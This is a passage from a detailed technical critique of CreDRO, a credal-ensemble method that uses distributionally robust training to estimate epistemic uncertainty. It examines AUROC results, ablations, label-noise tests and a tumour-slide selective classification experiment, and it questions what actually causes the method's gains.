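CreDRO has the highest score on every dataset, ahead of the best rival by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The standard deviations over the three repetitions are at most 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Wang and colleagues also tested credal Bayesian neural networks, a method that represents the network's weights as credal sets and needs more computation. They scored lowest of the credal methods on Places365, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet.

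Part of CreDRO's lead over the ordinary ensemble comes from its score rather than its training. The credal wrapper, which changes only the score, gains an average of 1.2 points across the five datasets, and CreDRO gains a further 1.4 points.

The comparison doesn't include the entropy of the ordinary ensemble's average prediction. In the 2024 wrapper experiments on CIFAR-10, this simple score matched or beat the wrapper's entropy gap. Without it, we can't tell how much of its lead CreDRO would keep over the best way of using ordinary networks.

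CreDRO's 2.1-point lead on ImageNet is probably inflated. With 15 networks, the wrapper, relative likelihood, credal ensembling and CreDE scored between 89.4% and 90.1% on ImageNet. With 20, all four dropped by about a point, although their scores on the other datasets mostly rose slightly. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. With 15 networks, CreDRO scored 90.9% on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best rival, which is closer to its lead on the other datasets.

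CreDRO also led with smaller ensembles:

| Method and number of networks | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, 5 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| Credal wrapper, 5 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| CreDRO, 5 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| CreDRO, 10 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 90.5 |

Five CreDRO networks do better on every dataset than 20 ordinary networks scored by disagreement, and about as well as 20 ordinary networks scored by the credal wrapper. Training and running 20 networks takes four times as much compute as training and running five.

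Adding networks to CreDRO doesn't extend the range of assumed shifts, which runs from 0.5 to 1 at every ensemble size. New networks only add intermediate values of δ, and in the mole example these don't widen the interval. Yet the average entropy gap on familiar images rose by about two thirds when the ensemble grew from five to 20 networks. Most of that increase probably comes from the random seeds, since every network also has its own starting weights.

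A detector with a high AUROC score can still raise many false alarms. If a user sets the threshold so that a 20-network CreDRO ensemble catches 95% of foreign images, the ensemble also flags 15.5% of familiar images when the foreign ones come from Fashion-MNIST, 29.7% when they come from Places365 and 37.2% when they come from ImageNet.

### Better accuracy with an unclear cause

To give a single prediction, CreDRO averages its networks' outputs. On the CIFAR-10 test images, this average was right 96.37% of the time, against 95.69% for the ordinary ensemble. Its calibration error was also lower, at 0.0038 against 0.0051, though both are below one percentage point. These results don't show how well either ensemble is calibrated after a shift, because the test images resemble the training images.

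Individual networks improved more than the ensemble did. CreDRO networks averaged 95.4% accuracy, and ordinary ones 94.3%. Wang and colleagues credit DRO for the difference, but their own figures make this doubtful. One of the 20 CreDRO networks has δ = 1, so it uses all 128 images of every batch and minimises the same loss as an ordinary network. It should therefore reach about 94.3%, but even the weakest CreDRO network reached 95.2%, and the strongest ordinary network reached only 94.5%. These figures are averages over three repetitions, which mostly differed by about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

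The two sets of training runs therefore seem to differ in something besides the selection of hard images, although Wang and colleagues describe the settings as the same. The difference could be a detail of the code, and it may have improved the AUROC scores as well. The result at the other end of the schedule is also surprising, because the network trained on the hardest half of each batch reached 95.4%, while in the CreDE experiments of 2024, the same kind of selection lowered the accuracy of ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10 from 93.3% to 91.5%.

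CreDRO's networks also agree more on familiar images than ordinary networks do, despite their different values of δ. With five networks, CreDRO's probability intervals on the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 0.018 wide, against 0.021 for the credal wrapper. Averaging 20 networks raises accuracy by 1.0 point for CreDRO and 1.4 for the ordinary ensemble, as expected if CreDRO's members make more similar predictions. Closer agreement on familiar images helps OOD detection because less disagreement is then enough to distinguish a foreign image. The closer agreement might simply result from the higher accuracy of CreDRO's networks.

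Training time is similar for all these methods. Training five networks took 6,260 seconds for the ordinary ensemble, 6,568 for CreDRO, 6,680 for relative likelihood and 6,760 for CreDE. CreDRO takes 5% longer than the ordinary ensemble because it sorts the losses in every batch.

### Damaged photographs

In the main test, most foreign images show things that CIFAR-10 has no class for. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C keep the classes but damage the test photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Wang and colleagues measured how well each uncertainty score separates damaged photographs from undamaged ones. They fine-tuned pre-trained ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and trained wide residual networks from scratch for CIFAR-100. They compared CreDRO with CreDE and with a version of CreDRO without credal sets.

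CreDRO performed best on both datasets, averaged over 15 runs. On CIFAR-10-C, its advantage over CreDE held as the damage increased, but on CIFAR-100-C, detection didn't improve steadily with severity. Wang and colleagues suggest that the severity levels reflect how damaged the pictures look to people, which may not match how unfamiliar they are to a network. They add that there is no agreement that detection *should* improve steadily. Both points are fair, but comparing the score with the network's accuracy at each level would be more informative, since a user mainly needs to know whether uncertainty rises where errors do.

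CreDE has no result on CIFAR-100-C because its intervals were about ten times narrower than CreDRO's, which was too narrow for the numerical solver. This is partly a measurement problem, since Wang and colleagues plotted both methods' average interval widths on these images, and an AUROC computed from the widths would have allowed at least a rough comparison.

The narrow intervals are still a bad sign for CreDE. In the main test, their average width on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images was 0.0009, about a twentieth of CreDRO's. In the 2024 experiments, CreDE had an average entropy gap of 0.356 bits on CIFAR-10 with the same δ, far more than such narrow intervals could produce. The width that a CreNet learns must therefore depend heavily on the architecture and training recipe.

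### Leaving the doubtful cases to a person

A lightly blurred photograph of a cat differs from the training data, but if the network still recognises the cat, the photograph doesn't need to be flagged as uncertain. Selective classification accounts for this when testing an uncertainty score. The system leaves its most uncertain inputs unclassified, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest.

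Suppose a classifier gets eight out of ten tissue images right. Refusing the two images with the highest uncertainty raises accuracy from 80% to 100% if those are the two it got wrong, but lowers it to 75% (six out of eight) if it got both right. Plotting accuracy against the share of refused images gives the accuracy–rejection curve. The curve rises if the uncertainty score is useful, and the area under it summarises the result.

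A more accurate classifier starts with a higher curve, even if its uncertainty score is no better. Wang and colleagues therefore also plot a normalised version:

relative improvement = (accuracy after refusals − original accuracy) / (100% − original accuracy)

A rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%, because both remove half of the original error rate.

The experiment used Camelyon17, a set of microscope slides of breast lymph nodes from five Dutch medical centres. The task is to decide whether a small image cut from a slide shows tumour tissue. The training images came from three centres that used scanners from one manufacturer, 3DHistech. The 255,968 test images came from the other two centres, one with a Philips scanner and one with a Hamamatsu scanner. A hospital faces a similar change when it adopts a classifier developed at another hospital. Each ensemble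 had five ResNet-34 networks, and the uncertainty score was the width of the probability interval for tumour.

CreDRO had the best curve, ahead of the ordinary ensemble and CreDE, both before and after normalisation. With CreDE, accuracy on the remaining images fell as the system refused more. The images it misclassified tended to have narrow intervals, so if a hospital had sent the images with the widest intervals to a pathologist, the machine would have been less accurate on the rest than if the hospital had chosen at random.

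This is a serious failure, because CreDE uses DRO to prepare for data that differ from the training data. The failure is consistent with the earlier calculation that CreDE's loss widens the intervals of easy examples and narrows those of hard ones, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They describe CreDE as overconfident on this task.

Camelyon17 is probably the paper's most relevant evidence for CreDRO, because the shift is real and the test measures how well a score finds errors. But the credal wrapper was not tested, so the experiment can't separate the effect of CreDRO's training from that of its score. The quarter of a million test images come from two centres and only part of a collection of 50 slides. Images from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases.

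A new scanner also changes the images themselves, which the CVaR guarantee doesn't cover. If DRO helped here, training on the hardest images must have given the networks features that also work with other scanners.

### Extensions and independent work

Wang and colleagues have tested CreDRO only on classification. The training would also work for predicting a number, such as the diameter of a tumour, if each network outputs a mean and a variance. In their outline, the credal set contains all weighted averages of the networks' bell curves. Suppose one network predicts 4 mm, another predicts 6 mm, and both give a variance of 1 mm². Weighting them equally gives a mean of 5 mm and a variance of 2 mm², half of which comes from the difference between the two predictions. Other weightings give means from 4 to 6 mm. Researchers have studied uncertainty measures for such sets much less than those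 for classification, and Wang and colleagues leave the theory and experiments to later work.

They also leave open whether another form of DRO would outperform CVaR and how to derive a single prediction from the credal set in a principled way.

Löhr and colleagues reimplemented CreDRO as a baseline for their work on risk-averse decisions, using ten networks and a floor of 0.5. Their own method, CreWare, builds a credal set from only one trained network and bases the size of the set on how many training examples resemble the new input.

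CreWare compares the network's internal features for the new input with those for every training example and gives each example a similarity between 0 and 1. The sum of these similarities is the evidence, and the share of the evidence that belongs to each class gives a local estimate p̂. The credal set then starts from all distributions p that satisfy

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / evidence

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from p̂, and α is the plausibility limit from the relative-likelihood method. Suppose 90% of the evidence about a mole comes from malignant examples, and α = 0.5. If the total evidence is 10, the interval for the probability of malignancy is about [0.75, 0.98]. If it is only 1, the interval is about [0.34, 1.00], and as the evidence approaches zero, the interval approaches [0, 1].

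In Young's two-region problem, CreWare would therefore indicate almost complete ignorance at X = 1 if the network has learned features that distinguish X = 1 from X = 0. If a network computes much the same features for an unfamiliar skin disease as for a common mole, the evidence will be high and the interval narrow.

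## Is it the assumed shift that produces the gain?

CreDRO detected foreign images better than every method it was compared with, and Wang and colleagues conclude that distributionally robust training gives much better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than random starting weights do. The gain supports this conclusion only if the assumed shifts caused it, but CreDRO differs from an ordinary ensemble in several ways. Its training concentrates on hard examples, each network is trained for a different assumed shift, and CreDRO measures epistemic uncertainty by the entropy gap of a credal set instead of the disagreement formula. The training runs may also have differed in some way unrelated to the method, since even the one CreDRO network trained on every image was unusually accurate.

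### Separating the training from the score

The paper compares four ensembles that separate the effect of the training from that of the score. Two contain ordinary networks that differ only in their seeds, one scored by disagreement and one by the entropy gap of the box (the credal wrapper). The other two contain networks trained by DRO with different values of δ. Scored by disagreement, such an ensemble is called EN-DRO, and scored by the entropy gap it is CreDRO. With 20 networks and CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the AUROC scores in per cent were:

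| Training | Score | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Disagreement | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary | Entropy gap | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| DRO | Disagreement | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| DRO | Entropy gap | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

On CIFAR-100, changing either the training or the score adds 1.0 point, and changing both adds 1.9. The two changes also contribute equally on SVHN, but the score matters more on Places365 and Fashion-MNIST. The training appears to matter more on ImageNet, but the credal wrapper's unexplained drop there at 20 networks makes that column less reliable.

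The ensembles of five networks don't have this problem, and their results are easier to interpret. Averaged over the five datasets, changing the training adds 1.4 points regardless of the score used, while the new score adds 1.3 points for any of the networks. About half of CreDRO's lead over an ordinary ensemble therefore comes from the score rather than from DRO.

The other half does come from the networks. Without a credal set, EN-DRO beats the ordinary ensemble by 0.8 to 1.2 points on Places365, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet at all four ensemble sizes. Results on SVHN are more erratic, with EN-DRO leading by 2.9 points with five networks but trailing by 0.1 with 15.

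This comparison covers only undamaged images from other datasets. The experiments on damaged photographs and on tissue images each left out some of the four ensembles, so neither can show how much the change in training contributes.

### Shrinking the assumed shift

If the assumed shifts cause the remaining gain, it should shrink when the shifts do. Wang and colleagues varied the floor, the smallest δ in the ensemble, from 0.5 to 0.9. Here are some of the results for five networks, with the credal wrapper added for comparison:

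| Ensemble of five | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreDRO, floor 0.5 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| CreDRO, floor 0.7 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 89.6 |
| CreDRO, floor 0.9 | 96.1 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 88.8 |

On four of the five datasets, the scores at floors of 0.5 and 0.9 are identical. On SVHN, they differ by 0.5 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.8 at the lower floor. Nearly all of the advantage over the credal wrapper remains at 0.9.

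A floor of 0.9 allows for very little shift. It caps an image's weight at 1.11, so a class that makes up 10% of the training data can grow to at most 11.1%. In a batch of 128 images, the five networks use the hardest 115, 118, 121, 124 and 128, so even the most pessimistic network skips only the 13 easiest.

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues list insensitivity to the floor as a practical strength, and it is convenient for a user who doesn't know how large a shift to expect. They explain the stable results by saying that the floor is only one belief about the worst case, while the ensemble always contains several levels of δ. This explanation isn't convincing, because at a floor of 0.9 all five levels lie between 0.9 and 1, so no network in the ensemble is trained for even a moderate shift.

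Ordinary training already emphasises hard examples, which counts against the idea that a mild emphasis on them is enough to produce the gain. If a network gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p. In the batch of eight photographs used to explain CVaR, this size is 0.91 for the hardest photograph and 0.05 for the easiest. The hardest four supply 85% of the total, and leaving out the easiest one removes less than 2%.

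Once a network has learned most of CIFAR-10, its easiest images contribute even less to each update. Leaving out the easiest tenth therefore barely changes the direction of an update, but makes it up to 11% larger because the loss is averaged over 115 images instead of 128. Training at δ = 0.9 is then close to ordinary training with a slightly higher learning rate, and it is hard to see why this should improve the AUROC by a point or more.

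An unrelated difference between the training runs would explain the results better, and would also account for the unusual accuracy of the CreDRO network with δ = 1. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (2021) gives another reason to doubt that emphasising hard images raised accuracy. It tested Selective Backprop, which skips many low-loss examples, on CIFAR-10. With half the examples selected, test error was 4.26%, against 4.28% for standard training.

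A further experiment, training an ensemble with CreDRO's own code at a floor of 1, could settle much of this. Every network would then have δ = 1, and CreDRO would become an ordinary ensemble scored by the entropy gap, as Wang and colleagues note. If it scored about 91.4% on CIFAR-100, the assumed shift would have contributed nothing there. If it scored 90.4%, like the credal wrapper, the whole gain would have to appear as the floor dropped from 1 to 0.9, then stop growing as the floor dropped further. Training five ordinary networks took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so the experiment would need little computing time.

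### Does each network need its own δ?

CreDRO differs from earlier uses of DRO by having each network assume a different shift. One could test whether this variation produces the gain by training all the networks at the same δ, say 0.75, and varying only the seeds. Wang and colleagues don't report such an ensemble.

An appendix instead compares three ways of spacing five values of δ between 0.5 and 1:

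| Spacing | δ of the five networks | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| Concentrated near 0.5 | 0.5, 0.53, 0.625, 0.78, 1 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| Concentrated near 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.85, 0.93, 1 | 96.4 | 91.4 |

The results for the other datasets are equally close, which shows that the spacing doesn't matter. But all three ensembles run from 0.5 to 1, so none of them shows what happens without a range.

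The width of the probability intervals, examined in another appendix, is a more direct test of the idea. If the spread between the networks reflects ignorance about the shift, a lower floor should give wider intervals. The appendix text reports that it generally does, but the figure caption states the opposite, that larger values of the floor generally lead to larger credal sets. The caption may be a mistake, since the text also gives a reason why a lower floor would widen the intervals. Even if it does widen them, this did not improve detection, because the AUROC stayed the same.

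The closest thing to an ensemble with a shared δ is the control from the 2024 CreDE experiments, in which training every network on the hardest half of each batch mostly made detection worse. This kind of training lowered accuracy in the 2024 study but not in the 2026 one, so an ensemble from the first can't serve as a control for the second, and the result doesn't show that the range of δ is what makes CreDRO work.

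### Random weights and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues included a control for the choice of examples, an ensemble called CreRAM that reweights the training examples at random instead of by their losses. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% label noise but not with clean labels, so these tests don't show whether random weights could have produced the gain in the main experiment.

The noise makes this a hard test for DRO, since wrong labels tend to have high losses. With 20% wrong labels, a batch of 128 images contains about 26 of them. If they all had high losses, they would make up 40% of the 64 images that the network with δ = 0.5 learns from. The test accuracies of the individual networks, in per cent, were:

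| Network | CreDRO, 10% noise | CreRAM, 10% noise | CreDRO, 20% noise | CreRAM, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| 3 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |

Wrong labels did not hurt CreDRO's networks with a small δ more than the others. At 20% label noise, network 1, which has the smallest δ, was 1.6 points more accurate than network 5, which has δ = 1. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that selecting examples by their loss has an effect, although it concerns accuracy rather than uncertainty.

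The gain in accuracy over ordinary training nevertheless shrank as label noise increased. CreDRO's networks were on average 1.1 points more accurate than the ordinary ensemble's with clean labels, 0.7 points with 10% noise and 0.3 points with 20%. At 20% noise, CreDE's networks had the highest average accuracy, 85.0%, compared with 84.7% for CreDRO's.

CreRAM is a weak control for uncertainty. The accuracy of its networks rises steadily from network 1 to network 5, as one would expect if the random weights are most uneven in network 1 and equal in network 5. If its ensemble is worse at detecting foreign images, the cause may be the networks' lower accuracy rather than the missing emphasis on hard examples.

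Wang and colleagues say one of CreDRO's strengths is robustness to symmetric label noise, in which wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes. However, CreDE had better detection results than CreDRO in some of the tests with Fashion-MNIST.

Results from other work point in the opposite direction. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and compared standard training with Selective Backprop. It also tried replacing images with meaningless ones, made by shuffling pixels or by drawing Gaussian noise. The test errors in per cent were:

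| Training data | Standard training | Half of the examples selected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| 25% random labels | 8.53 | 9.03 |
| 50% random labels | 13.27 | 14.66 |
| 50% shuffled pixels | 6.88 | 7.71 |
| 50% Gaussian noise | 6.72 | 8.47 |

About 22.5% of the labels here are wrong, because some of the 25% assigned at random happen to be correct. That is close to the higher noise level in the CreDRO test, where emphasising high losses helped, whereas here it hurt. The two tests used different rules for selecting examples and apparently different training recipes, since the standard network here made far fewer errors than the ordinary networks in the CreDRO paper did at a similar noise level. Neither result alone shows that DRO tolerates wrong labels.

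Most tests of OOD detection avoid label noise. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) points out that the usual training sets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have been carefully curated and reliably annotated. In practice, annotators get distracted, click the wrong button or lack expertise, and some images are ambiguous even to experts. Mistakes due to ambiguity or lack of expertise fall mainly on difficult images. If most of the wrongly labelled moles are ones that doctors also find hard, DRO gives extra weight to the least reliable labels. Symmetric noise doesn't reproduce this effect because it changes labels at random, regardless of how difficult the image is.

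### Networks that fit every training example

The lack of sensitivity to δ may have a deeper cause. Large networks can often fit all of their training data, and reweighting then has little left to change. The average over the worst fraction δ is at least the overall average loss, and at most that average divided by δ:

average loss ≤ CVaR at level δ ≤ average loss / δ

If ordinary training brings the average loss down to 0.002, then CVaR at δ = 0.5 is at most 0.004. Ordinary training has therefore almost solved the DRO problem at δ = 0.5, and the same is true for every δ between 0.5 and 1.

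This undermines the example in which CreDRO gave an irregular mole the interval [0.8, 0.9]. The only input to the networks in that example was whether a mole was irregular. A large network takes the whole photograph as input and can memorise which irregular moles in the training set were harmless. It can then give each training photograph a probability near 1 for its recorded label, whatever δ is, which leaves the intervals on those photographs with almost no width. The intervals on new photographs depend on how each network generalises, which the objective doesn't determine.

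Reweighting can still influence which of the many perfect fits a network reaches, but its influence fades as the fit gets tighter. Suppose a network's limited capacity forces the logit margins of two training examples (the correct class's logit minus the other one) to add up to a fixed total. Training minimises the sum of their losses, with the first example counted twice. If the total is 4, the best margins are about 2.4 and 1.6, and the probabilities of the correct classes are 0.92 and 0.83. With equal weights, both would be 0.88. If the total is 20, the best margins are about 10.3 and 9.7, and both probabilities exceed 0.9999. The double weight still makes the first margin about 0.7 larger than the second, but this no longer noticeably affects the probabilities.

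For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues stress regularisation in their work on group DRO. A stronger penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, keeps a network from fitting all the training data, so some loss remains for DRO to redistribute. For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used settings from public code for ordinary ResNet-18 training, with 200 passes through the data and a weight decay of 0.0005. They trained CreDRO and the baselines with the same settings, which is fair to the baselines but may leave little loss for DRO to redistribute.

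The label-noise results suggest that these networks fit their training data closely, though test accuracy doesn't measure this directly. With 20% noise, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 94.3% to 84.4%. A network that had learned only from the correct labels would probably have lost much less, so these networks seem to have learned many of the wrong labels too.

A close fit would explain the nearly identical results at floors of 0.5 and 0.9. It can't be the full explanation, because accuracy did depend on δ at 20% noise, and it doesn't explain why CreDRO beats the credal wrapper. If reweighting changes little, the two should perform alike, which makes the unexplained difference between the training runs an even more likely source of the gain.

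### Foreign datasets lie outside the assumed shifts

Even if the missing controls showed that DRO improves OOD detection, they would not confirm that the networks' disagreement represents uncertainty about the assumed shifts, because the foreign datasets in these tests fall outside those shifts. Reweighting images of animals and vehicles cannot produce images of house numbers. The AUROC scores also show that the datasets fall outside the assumed shifts, given a limit that follows from the cap on the weights, though the CreDRO paper doesn't derive it.

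At δ = 0.5, the most recognisable shift replaces the whole population with one half of it, such as a clinic that sees only the irregular moles. The best possible detector gives every irregular mole a higher score than every regular one. Now compare a random mole from the clinic with a random mole from the training population. Half of the time the training mole is regular and scores lower. The other half of the time both are irregular and tie, which counts as half a win. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 75%, and no detector can do better on any shift in the set. For other values of δ,

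highest possible AUROC = 1 − δ/2

CreDRO's scores with 20 networks range from 91.1% on ImageNet to 97.4% on SVHN. All are far above 75%, the limit at the default floor, so none of the five foreign datasets can belong to the set. At a floor of 0.9 the limit is 55%, yet the five-network ensemble reached 96.1% on SVHN. A set that includes a shift as recognisable as SVHN would need a δ of about 0.05 or less.

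CreDRO can still be good at detecting images unlike its training data. Training on hard examples may teach the networks features that respond strongly to unfamiliar content. But then the benefit would be a side effect, and the theory of DRO doesn't predict how large it should be or for which inputs it should appear.

OOD detection is a poor test for a shift that does belong to the set. Most patients at a clinic with more elderly people look like patients the training hospital has seen, and an alarm for each of them would be useless. The doctor needs a probability of malignancy that remains approximately right for the new mixture of patients. Researchers could test this with CIFAR-10's existing labels by building test sets in which some classes or kinds of difficult image are up to twice as common as before. They could then check whether networks with a small δ have lower losses on the worst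 of these mixtures, and whether the intervals contain the correct probabilities.

### No correct amount to compare with

Wang and colleagues use OOD detection partly because there is no ground truth for epistemic uncertainty. This matters because CreDRO's entropy gap grows with the number of networks. The paper's figures imply an average gap on CIFAR-100 images of about 1.3 bits with five networks and 1.9 bits with 20, out of a possible 3.32. The reported ignorance increases by almost half, although all the networks learned from the same images. The AUROC rises by only 1.1 points, and we can't tell from it which of the two gaps is closer to the truth.

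No CIFAR-10 class is correct for a photograph of a house number, so there is no true probability of "frog" for an interval to contain. The experiment can show that the ensemble reacts to such images, but it can't check whether the bounds are correct.

Juergens and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, proposed a reference value for epistemic uncertainty. They draw new training sets from the same source, train a network on each and use the resulting distribution of predictions as the standard. By this standard, the confidence bounds of evidential deep learning, in which a single network estimates its own uncertainty, were substantially wrong. This test is stricter than OOD detection because it checks the amount of uncertainty. But like the reweighted training sets of Jain and Bates, it only covers the uncertainty due to sampling from one distribution, so a method could match the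 standard and still miss the ignorance at X = 1 in Young's two-region problem.

Labels from the place of use allow a different check, which needs no reference value. If every interval contains the true probability, the share of malignant moles in any large group chosen without looking at the labels should lie between the group's average lower and upper bounds, apart from chance. For example, if the intervals for 1,000 moles at the clinic have average bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, between about 100 and 300 of the moles should be malignant. If 450 are, many of the intervals must be wrong.

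CreDRO's ideal intervals can fail this check even for a shift its training assumes. At the clinic where only 1% of moles are malignant, a few hundred labelled moles would show that the interval of [0.8, 0.9] for irregular moles is far too high.

Passing the check is weaker evidence that the intervals are right than failing it is that they are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 moles are malignant, every interval of [0.1, 0.3] may be correct, but it is also possible that half of the moles had a true probability of 0 and the other half 0.4, in which case every interval was wrong. Dividing the moles into smaller groups, for example by age or scanner, can expose such errors if the groups separate the two kinds of mole. Very wide intervals also pass easily, so one has to report their width. The Camelyon17 experiment is well suited to applying the check to CreDRO, CreDE and the credal wrapper, because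 it has two classes, a real change of scanner and labels for all of its test images.
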